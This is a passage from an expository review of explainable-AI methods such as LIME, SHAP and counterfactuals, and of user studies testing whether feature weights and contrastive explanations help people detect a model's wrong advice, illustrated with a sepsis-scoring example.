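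In an exact least-squares fit of the flu model, the coefficients would instead approach 0.6 and 0.5 as the kernel narrowed. But the standard software adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which dominates the fit once the altered copies have almost no weight. With 1,000 copies of each kind and a kernel that divides a copy's weight by 100,000 for each missing symptom, the default penalty would shrink the two coefficients to about 0.006 and 0.005.

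Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, a version of LIME that draws its altered copies closer to the case when the user asks for a narrower view, instead of drawing them everywhere and giving distant ones less weight. They measured fit by R², which is 1 if the surrogate matches the black box perfectly on the altered copies and 0 if it does no better than a constant. For a small neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, the average R² was 0.31 with LIME and 0.79 with s-LIME, each at its best width.

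LIME and s-LIME were also tested on a readable model of the same data, so the features it used were known. LIME's explanations included 52 percent of those features on average, and s-LIME's included all of them. In the original 2016 tests on book and DVD reviews, LIME had recovered over 90 percent, so its success on text does not carry over to all tabular data. s-LIME can't handle text, and it offers little improvement for decision trees and random forests, whose outputs change in steps and so are flat almost everywhere at close range.

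### Random copies and impossible patients

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different weights. Using more copies reduces the differences, but slowly. In Garreau and von Luxburg's bound, halving the error takes four times as many copies. With a narrow kernel and more than about ten inputs, the number their theory requires becomes impractical. Small differences can also have too much effect on a ranked list. If heart rate and age have true weights of 0.20 and 0.19, they may swap places between runs, and a list of the top five features may include one in the first run and the other in the second.

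Several extensions of LIME try to reduce this instability. Gaudel and colleagues describe OptiLIME, whose inventors found that wider kernels give more stable explanations. It searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. Another, DLIME, uses clustering to find real training cases near the one in question and fits the surrogate to those.

Using real cases also avoids a problem that generating more random copies can't fix. Standard tabular LIME draws each input independently, so any correlation between inputs disappears. It might create an impossible patient, whose blood pressure is lower when the heart contracts than when it relaxes. The black box's training data included no such patient, so its output could be almost anything, but LIME still fits the surrogate to that output along with the rest. The doctor's list may therefore partly reflect the model's outputs for impossible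 patients.

### When methods disagree

An analyst who doubts one explanation can run another method and compare. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought the weights were not comparable between methods, so they looked at which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another, and would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

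The researchers turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same sepsis score:

| Position | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lactate (+) | lactate (+) |
| 2 | heart rate (+) | heart rate (−) |
| 3 | age (+) | white cell count (+) |
| 4 | temperature (+) | age (+) |

The lists share three of their top four features, so feature agreement is 75 percent. Rank agreement is 50 percent, because only lactate and heart rate have the same position in both. Sign agreement is also 50 percent, because only lactate and age have the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement is 25 percent, because only lactate matches in both position and sign. The remaining two measures apply to features the user chooses. One is an ordinary rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. That share is 100 percent for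 lactate, heart rate and age, even though the methods disagree on whether the heart rate raised the score.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. They ran the sampling-based methods with enough samples for their explanations to settle, so run-to-run noise does not account for the results. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. With images, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 percent of their top patches, but two of the gradient methods produced rankings of individual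 pixels with a correlation of only 0.001. The 2025 study found a similar problem with rule-based explanations, with conflicting anchors on every dataset.

As LIME's and SHAP's different weights for fever showed, disagreement between methods doesn't prove that either has misdescribed the model. But a hospital that displays only one method's list of reasons has chosen one of several possible accounts, and the doctor has no way of knowing that another method would have put a different reason first.

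The people who make that choice seem to have little basis for it. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods in their work. When participants saw a disagreement, they preferred Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the comparisons that included it. The most common reasons for preferring a method were that it had better theory behind it or was more recent (33 percent), or that its explanation matched their intuition (32 percent). Of 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five could not resolve them, and two proposed measuring fidelity.

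Choosing between explanations by intuition is particularly unwise here, because the one that looks strange may be the one that shows a fault in the model.

### Data scientists who trusted the tools too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists could use two such tools to find faults. One was SHAP, and the other displayed the curves of an additive model. They did not test LIME. They planted common faults in census data on income and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of the tools to answer questions about the model. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. Another participant saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

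On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. These results look much worse than those of the husky experiment, but that classifier had one glaring fault, visible in the highlighted patches of the photographs, while a table of census data has many more places to look. The study had no group that worked without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered.

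Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts scrambled to present the least important features as the most important. This group was as confident in the explanations as the group that saw the real ones, but less confident in the underlying model. Few people in either group voiced suspicion, and scrambling made no difference to how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

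People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. But both groups were generally willing to deploy the model, so readability alone did not make people critical of it. Innocent-looking explanations also do not prove to an auditor that a model is fair, since research that Krishna and colleagues cite shows that a dishonest developer can build a discriminatory model that produces them.

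### An impossibility theorem

Even a careful reader may be unable to answer some questions from a perfectly computed explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it has the exact-sum property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and its base value is the average output for a set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's weight depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods that Krishna's team compared.

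A model with a single input is enough to show the problem. Its SHAP weight is simply the output for the patient minus the average output for the reference cases. Suppose the patient's lactate is 3, and half of the reference patients have a lactate of 1 and half have 5. Here are four models' risk scores, in percent, at different levels of lactate:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 (patient) | 4 | 5 | SHAP weight |
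|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rising | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 0 |
| B, falling | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| C, flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D, rising then flat | 5 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 65 | 15 |

A doctor who reads a weight of zero can't tell whether a slightly lower lactate would have lowered the score, raised it or left it unchanged. Models A and D behave identically for any lactate between 2 and 4, but their surrogate weights differ because the models behave differently for patients quite unlike this one.

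Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method, for any case and any two kinds of nearby behaviour one wants to tell apart, provided the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. No rule for reading the weights can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. In medical testing terms, any such rule's guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 100 percent, the same total as for a test whose result doesn't depend on the patient's condition.

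The theorem applies to two questions that people often use feature weights to answer. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether the model responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In one clinical study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers interpreted near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the measured benefit. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

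This result describes the worst case, and a hospital's model might be far from it. The researchers therefore also trained neural networks on five tables of data and three collections of images, and tested the methods on both kinds of question about these networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on the images.

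The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose weights need not add up as completeness requires, but LIME has the same problem. If the five lactate levels stand for five of LIME's ranges, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula also gives models A, B and C a weight of zero. Bilodeau's experiments used a version of LIME that had no ranges and drew its copies close to the case, so its better results may not hold for the standard software.

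Anyone who can run the model can answer the doctor's question directly by querying it twice more, at lactate levels of 2 and 4. The results distinguish the rising, falling and flat models. SHAP and LIME also query the model many times, but they reduce the results to one number per input, which loses the information she needs.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries are needed to detect whether a 5 percent change in the inputs can move the output by 1 percent, assuming the output never changes faster than the inputs do. By their formula, five random queries give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting such an effect for one input. For ten inputs that may change together, it takes roughly 20,000. The test never gives a false positive. That many queries is manageable for a sepsis score but prohibitively expensive for a model that charges by the query.

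### Ways to make explanations more reliable

LIME's inventors suggested showing users how well the surrogate fits, and tests by Gaudel and colleagues support this suggestion. The width that gave the highest R² also gave the explanations that best matched the features the model really used. For complex models, the best width varied between cases, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three cases given to one deep network. Software would therefore have to check the fit for each case, and could warn the doctor when it was poor.

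Some uses of the weights can mislead even when the surrogate fits well. The surrogate for the flu patient in the original example has an R² of 0.95 but misleads a doctor who subtracts the weight for cough. R² also measures the fit on LIME's artificial copies, including any impossible ones.

Hospital staff who audit a model have time to do ten runs and see which features stay at the top, so they will not mistake sampling noise for a finding. But all ten runs use the same kernel width and the same ranges, and if these settings obscure lactate's importance, they will do so every time. Varying the settings as well would be a stronger check.

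Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then choosing a method that answers it. Liaw and colleagues' 2026 method for tracing a language model's answer similarly estimates one clearly defined quantity. The emergency doctor also has a definite question, which is what the score would be if the seizure had not raised her patient's lactate. She could enter a normal value and run the model again, which would give the model's exact output for the edited record without a surrogate. She would still have to guess what the lactate would have been without the seizure, and a normal lactate combined with the patient's other readings might be rare in the training data.

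## Whether feature weights help people reject wrong advice

Even an accurate list of the sepsis model's feature weights helps the emergency doctor only if it leads her to treat right and wrong scores differently. The 2016 experiments on LIME did not test this with people. Several groups have since run experiments in which people make real choices using a model's advice, some of it wrong, while the researchers vary the information shown with it. The main experiments used crowd workers on tasks that need little training, so they show how lay people read such lists but not how clinicians do.

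### Models that outperform their users

Explanations look most useful when the model is much better at the task than the people it advises. Lai and Tan, for example, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 percent of the time alone and about 75 percent of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87 percent of the time. In a task like this, people become more accurate just by accepting more advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) point out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that the explanations in that study made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

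*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight studies in which explanations made people more accurate. In all eight, the model alone was more accurate than people working with it. For its own study, Bansal's team therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct mistakes the other made.

The study involved 1,626 crowd workers and three tasks. In two of the tasks, workers read 50 reviews of either beers or Amazon books and judged whether each was mainly positive or negative. The model was right on 84 percent of each set. In the third task, workers answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions, and the model got 65 percent right. Workers on the review tasks learned after each answer whether it was correct. They earned a bonus if they got more than 90 percent right,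 which they could not do by copying the model.

About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that contributed most to the model's answer. The researchers found no method that gave sensible explanations for the logic questions, so one of them wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

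On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model alone 84 percent. With the model's answer and confidence, people were right 89 percent of the time, which is complementary performance because it beats both the people and the model alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights, they were right 88 percent of the time. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence figure did on any of the three tasks.

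This lack of change came from two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception, because people who saw LIME's highlights did about 5 percent better when the model was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of these mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the model fail on easy reviews and learned to rely on it less. In about 30 percent of the comments they analysed from this task, participants said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11 percent for the logic questions.

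In one version, a researcher tried to improve the explanations by picking out the most convincing phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 53 percent of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38 percent for the equivalent LIME explanations, but participants were no more accurate with the hand-picked ones.

Another version highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was below its median of about 89 percent. Encouraging doubt there was sensible, because that half of the reviews contained seven of the model's eight mistakes. People agreed with the model less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The model was still right on 18 of the 25, and people lost accuracy whenever they rejected one of its correct answers.

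Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the model. In the sample of comments, 42 percent of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, 9 percent said they used them to read faster, and 5 percent mentioned checking the model's reasoning with them.

### Confidence figures and feature weights

In Bansal's experiment, everyone who received the model's advice also saw its confidence, so the results do not show what feature weights do when confidence is hidden. Zhang and colleagues tested confidence and feature weights separately. Their participants read eight facts about a person from 1994 census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the model's answer and, if it differed from their own, chose between the two. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of model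 confidence, between 50 and 100 percent, so that cases the model was unsure about would be common. On these cases the model was right 75 percent of the time, and people alone were right about 65 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as a frequency such as being correct 9 times out of 10 on similar individuals. When confidence was above 80 percent, these participants switched to the model's answer more often than those who did not see the figure. The participants who did not see it relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. In Lee and See's terms, the confidence figure gave people's trust more resolution.

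However, their final answers were no more accurate. The cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people, and the model was more accurate than people at every level of its confidence. If the model is right on 55 percent of its least confident cases, for example, and people are right on 52 percent, someone who sensibly distrusts the model on those cases and uses her own judgement will do slightly worse. On the confident cases, people and the model seldom disagreed, so there was little to gain by switching.

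Zhang's team also tried to give people an advantage by training a version of the model without marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and telling participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the reduced model was almost as accurate on ordinary test data (83 percent, versus 84 percent for the full model). The emergency doctor may have a larger advantage, since she knows about her patient's seizure.

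In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence figure. They relied on the model as much when its confidence was low as when it was high, just like people who had seen only its prediction. A trained reader could have worked out the model's confidence from the chart, because the bars for and against a prediction nearly cancel when confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most people looked at whether the longest bars made sense. The model often predicted a high income mainly because someone was married, and that reason looks equally sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong.

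The experiment that compared showing people confidence figures, feature weights or neither had only 27 participants, nine in each group. It could easily have missed a modest benefit, so on its own it is weak evidence against feature weights. Bansal's experiment was much larger and also suggests that they don't help, but it tested whether explanations add anything when people already have a confidence figure.

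### Faults in plain view

Feature weights from LIME or SHAP might fail because they describe the model badly. Showing people the model itself rules this out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did so in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments where 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction from a linear model. Only some also saw the model's coefficients. The model used either all eight facts or just the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

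In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had made up, with three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the three bathrooms added $1.05 million and the prediction was much too high. People who were shown the model's coefficients could see the $350,000 figure on the screen.

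Seeing the two-feature model's coefficients made people better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have done better by copying their model's predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw coefficients corrected the inflated prediction less than the others did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to match national prices, gave similar results.

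The apartment with two bathrooms was real, so the researchers could compare estimates with its actual price. People without a model came closest, people with a black-box model did worse, and people who saw the model's coefficients did worst. But on ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one.

The third experiment changed the order of events. The 1,000 participants first estimated the price of every apartment without knowing that a model would be involved. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model, a measure called weight of advice:

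weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight on the prediction is 0.25. People gave the two-feature model with visible coefficients about the same weight as the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make them worse at correcting the model's errors.

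Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought this happened because people who had studied the apartments first had already had a chance to notice the strange number of bathrooms, while people in the earlier experiments had been busy reading coefficients. They tested this on another 800 people by telling some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't. The warning essentially eliminated this difference and led people to move further from the inflated predictions.

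A list of weights can therefore distract an operator from the case. The doctor might do better to examine her patient and form her own view before looking at the screen, or to have software that warns her when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue it. Displaying the coefficients thus helped people looking for weaknesses in the model, even though it hindered people pricing a single apartment. This fits the LIME experiments, in which explanations worked well for auditing.

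### Wrong advice with strange reasons

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, report a much more favourable result. In 2019 they asked 4,302 crowd workers to read one sentence each from a radiology report and decide whether it described something normal or abnormal. Of them, 882 had no help, 1,740 saw a model's answer, and 1,680 saw both the answer and the words that had influenced it most. For a sentence about a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, those words were "normal" and "clear".

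At least three people read each sentence under each condition, and Genc and colleagues scored the majority answer against experts' labels. Because each person read only one sentence, there was no first answer to compare with the final one. The researchers instead used the unaided group's majority answer to estimate what people would have thought before seeing any advice. The table shows how often the advised groups were right on sentences that the unaided group got wrong.

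| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Model wrong | 25% | 50% |

In the bottom row, explanations apparently helped people reject wrong advice, even when their first impression would have agreed with it. Neither Bansal's study of beer reviews nor the study of apartments with extra bathrooms found a similar effect.

The kind of explanation probably accounts for some of the difference. The model in this study classified sentences by single words and pairs of words, and one of its two versions was trained on only about 145 sentences. When it wrongly classified a sentence as abnormal, the explanation could highlight words like "left" or "canal", and a lay person can see that these are not signs of disease. Ribeiro and colleagues had assumed this situation when they argued that people could use their own knowledge to reject a prediction. It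 did not arise in the other experiments. Being married is a plausible sign of a higher income, and a hostile beer review that begins with praise contains positive phrases for LIME to highlight.

The comparison group also matters. Bansal's participants had a confidence figure before any explanation was added, so the explanation had to improve on it. Without an explanation, Genc's participants had only the model's answer and the one sentence they were judging, with no earlier cases from which to learn how good the model was.

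The result is less solid than one might expect from the number of participants. Only 184 of the 1,048 group decisions concerned sentences that the unaided group got wrong. Judging from how often the model erred, the figures of 25 and 50 percent probably come from about 50 decisions in total. Majority voting also magnifies differences between individuals. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance, that rises to about 78 percent, so a 10-point gap between individuals becomes a gap of more than 13 points between groups.

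Explanations made no significant difference on the sentences that the unaided group got right. These include the cases in which wrong advice could lead someone to abandon a correct answer, a serious risk for a doctor who rightly doubts the advice. Genc and colleagues do not report those cases separately. Their abstract says that explanations were more effective when the model was confident, but their regression table shows a clear effect for the less confident predictions and almost none for the more confident ones.

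### Pooled results

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on its task, so it helps to combine many experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all using tasks with right or wrong answers. He expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

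| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with explained advice scores higher than a randomly chosen person without advice about 64 percent of the time. With a difference of 0.09, a person with explained advice scores higher than a person with unexplained advice about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In Bansal's beer reviews, advised people's scores had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points, so a difference of 0.09 would be about half a point. Nearly all the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

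Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment, and selective reporting. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the difference was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall difference fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero. The larger benefit over no advice did not depend on weak studies. It was 0.62 in the low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, though that gap could be due to chance.

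Feature weights and related displays had an average effect of 0.11 compared with unexplained advice. The average was 0.07 for explanations that showed similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, among which Haag included anchors. Only the effect of feature weights was significantly above zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. The confidence interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes the estimate for feature weights, so counterfactuals could help as much as feature weights do.

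These averages also combine studies in which the unexplained advice came with a confidence figure and studies in which it did not, and Haag had to treat both as the same baseline. More importantly, he pooled overall accuracy, so his results do not show whether any improvement came from people rejecting wrong advice.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which counts the same evidence as 74 studies, suggests that explanations work better when people learn whether their answers were right.

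### Useless explanations and unused ones

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use what it contained. A designer would replace the explanation in the first case and perhaps train its users in the second. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose three measures that help tell these cases apart. They note that about half of the results Vaccaro's team pooled involved explanations, and that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

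The measures compare real people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each outcome follows from what she sees and always makes the best choice. Let R(V) be her average score when she sees only the information V. Let X be everything the operator can observe about a case, including facts that the model lacks, and let A be the decisions the operator makes without the explanation. Then

theoretic value = R(X) − R(nothing)

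human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A)

behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain by telling cases apart instead of treating them all alike. It does not depend on the choice of explanation, so if it is close to zero, no explanation can do much good and the designer should look for a different task. The human-complementary value is the part of that potential gain that people are not already achieving. Experiments like Bansal's measure the behavioural value.

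An ideal decision-maker who has the model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from them. Guo and colleagues prove this. LIME can help a real doctor only if she cannot extract everything relevant from the record herself, or if the list of weights reminds her of something she knows.

### A worked case

Suppose again that the sepsis model is right on 80 of 100 patients. Twenty of them have recently had a seizure, which the doctor knows about but which is not in the record. The model is right on only 5 of these 20 and on 75 of the other 80. A score is the number of correct decisions.

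Without any information about individual patients, the best policy is to follow all the advice, which gives 80 correct decisions. With everything the doctor can observe, the best policy is to override the advice for the 20 seizure patients and follow it for the rest, which gives 15 + 75 = 90 correct decisions. The theoretic value is the difference, 10 correct decisions.

Without an explanation, the doctor overrides the advice for eight of the seizure patients and is right in seven cases. She also follows 79 correct recommendations, so she makes 86 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who saw only her choices could not improve on them, so R(A) is 86 and the human-complementary value is 4.

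Now suppose that an experiment adds a list of feature weights and the doctor still makes 86 correct decisions. The behavioural value is zero, and the reason depends on what the list contained. Consider two possible lists:

| Ideal decision-maker sees | Lactate comes first for all 20 seizure patients and 20 others | Lactate comes first only for the 20 seizure patients |
|---|---|---|
| The list alone | 80 | 90 |
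| The list and the doctor's own decisions | 86 | 90 |
| Everything the doctor can observe | 90 | 90 |

In the middle column, assume the model is right on all 20 other patients. It is then right on 25 of the 40 patients for whom lactate comes first, so someone who had only the list should still follow the advice for all 40. Adding the doctor's decisions does not help. The list could be useful only by prompting her to ask whether a seizure had raised the lactate, and a designer might do better to put that question on the screen.

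In the right-hand column, the list alone is enough to identify the patients whose scores are usually wrong. If the doctor still makes only 86 correct decisions, she is not using information she has been shown, and training or a clearer display might help. If she had already overridden the advice for all 20 seizure patients, she would have made 90 correct decisions without the list, and neither version could have improved on that.

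### What earlier experiments could have found

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to Bansal's review tasks and to Lai and Tan's fake hotel reviews. In the review tasks, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. It is unsurprising, then, that accuracy changed by only −2 to +1 percentage points, depending on the task and the explanation. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment.

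People had much more room to improve on the hotel reviews, since they were barely better than chance at spotting fakes. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals. Random highlights cannot show which predictions are wrong, so much of the gain probably came from people following a model that was far more accurate than they were.

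The method requires past cases with known outcomes, and it is harder to apply to text and images. Every X-ray is different, so an ideal decision-maker who had seen the answers could memorise them and get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into groups and testing the resulting policy on held-back cases. The estimates depend partly on how well the groups capture what matters to the decision.

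They also tried the method on chest X-rays, where the decision was whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not performing one scores 0.5. The ideal decision-maker therefore performs a biopsy whenever the chance of disease exceeds 50 percent. Using the full information about each patient raised her average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what she could achieve without it. LIME and SHAP explanations, seen alone, gave her less of this gain than similar past cases did, and none of the explanations added much to the human decisions. Those decisions came from rules applied to written radiology reports, not from doctors asked about a biopsy, so the example mainly illustrates the calculation. A hospital could make the same calculation with its own records and a sample of its doctors' unaided decisions before showing anyone an explanation.

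## Whether contrastive and selective explanations work better

In Haag's pooled results, counterfactuals improved accuracy no more than feature weights did. But the social-science account is about more than accuracy. If good explanations are contrastive and selective, people who receive them should be more satisfied, understand the model better, make better decisions with it, or learn more about the task. An explanation can bring one of these benefits without the others.

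Researchers have proposed many more of these explanations than they have tested. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7 percent of papers proposing a counterfactual method tested it with users. Existing tests often lack a useful comparison. People given a contrastive explanation may do better than people given none simply because they have more information. To show that the contrast itself helps, an experiment needs another group that gets a non-contrastive explanation.

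### What people prefer

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 698 people in the United States for *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. Each person imagined receiving one automated decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. One listed every factor. Three were short contrasts that compared the person with someone who got the opposite outcome, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves.

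Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest on every measure, including how understandable and trustworthy it was, which is the opposite of what the social-science account predicts. For the refused loan, however, they favoured the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant, probably because both show what to change. Some people also judged explanations by whether they agreed with them. In written comments, 135 people referred to particular features, and one wrote that being unemployed was the critical problem and nothing else mattered. An explanation can therefore rank highly because it repeats what the reader already believes.

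Contrastive explanations did somewhat better in Winikoff (2026), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a study of software agents that choose actions based on beliefs and goals. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer has only two of those parts: it had a card, and it prefers using its own. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and that these increased trust and perceived understanding. In some situations, giving a full explanation was worse than giving none.

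Preferences also depend on what people want to do. A patient, like a refused applicant, wants to change the outcome. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), 68.6 percent of patients used counterfactual recommendations when suggesting ways to reduce a risk, a much higher proportion than among health professionals.

### What people understand of the model

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested understanding directly. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual, with advice from a fictitious system. One group saw contrastive rules, which stated the threshold, such as a certain temperature, at which the advice would have changed. Another group saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the opposite advice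 had proved correct. A third group saw only the advice.

After 18 practice cases, all participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor, although people without explanations named it correctly nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. The rules made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

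With only 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But Röber and colleagues found the same thing with 236 people, who estimated house prices with a model's help. Some saw feature weights, some a single counterfactual house, and some a range of feature values that would have changed the prediction. When they later guessed the model's predictions for new houses, no group did significantly better than people who had seen no explanation.

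Contrastive explanations may even help less than non-contrastive ones. Van der Waa's team cites work by Lim and colleagues in which rules explaining why a system did something improved understanding more than rules explaining why it did not do what the user expected.

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, tried to explain why a sales forecast was badly wrong rather than roughly right, a question that should suit a contrastive explanation. Their method lists a store's most important features and the range each would need to be in for a reasonable forecast. In one example, advertising costs were 18,161, above the reasonable range of 8,290 to 15,322. LIME was no use for this, because it picked out nearly the same features whether the forecast was good or bad.

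The study had 75 participants, from a Dutch retailer and the University of Amsterdam. Those who saw the ranges agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why the model made large errors. They did not trust the model more or support its use more, which is reasonable given that they had just learned about its errors. They answered 81.1 percent of questions about those errors correctly, but the control group was not asked these questions, so there is no baseline for comparison.

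The method could help an auditor but not someone using a forecast, because it needs the actual sales figure to calculate the ranges. Even without that requirement, it would be poor at warning of bad forecasts. All five top features were out of range in 48 percent of the bad forecasts and 24 percent of the others. About 4 percent of forecasts were bad, so flagging every forecast with all five features out of range would catch about 19 bad ones per 1,000 forecasts, along with 230 acceptable ones.

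### Whether people make better decisions

Van der Waa's team tested decisions in a second experiment with 45 new participants. This time the system was right in two thirds of cases, and participants learned during practice whether their answers had been correct. The system's errors followed a pattern. For example, a temperature above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the system applied this rule only above 31. The rule-based explanations stated the system's thresholds, so an attentive participant could have compared them with the feedback and worked out where the advice would be wrong.

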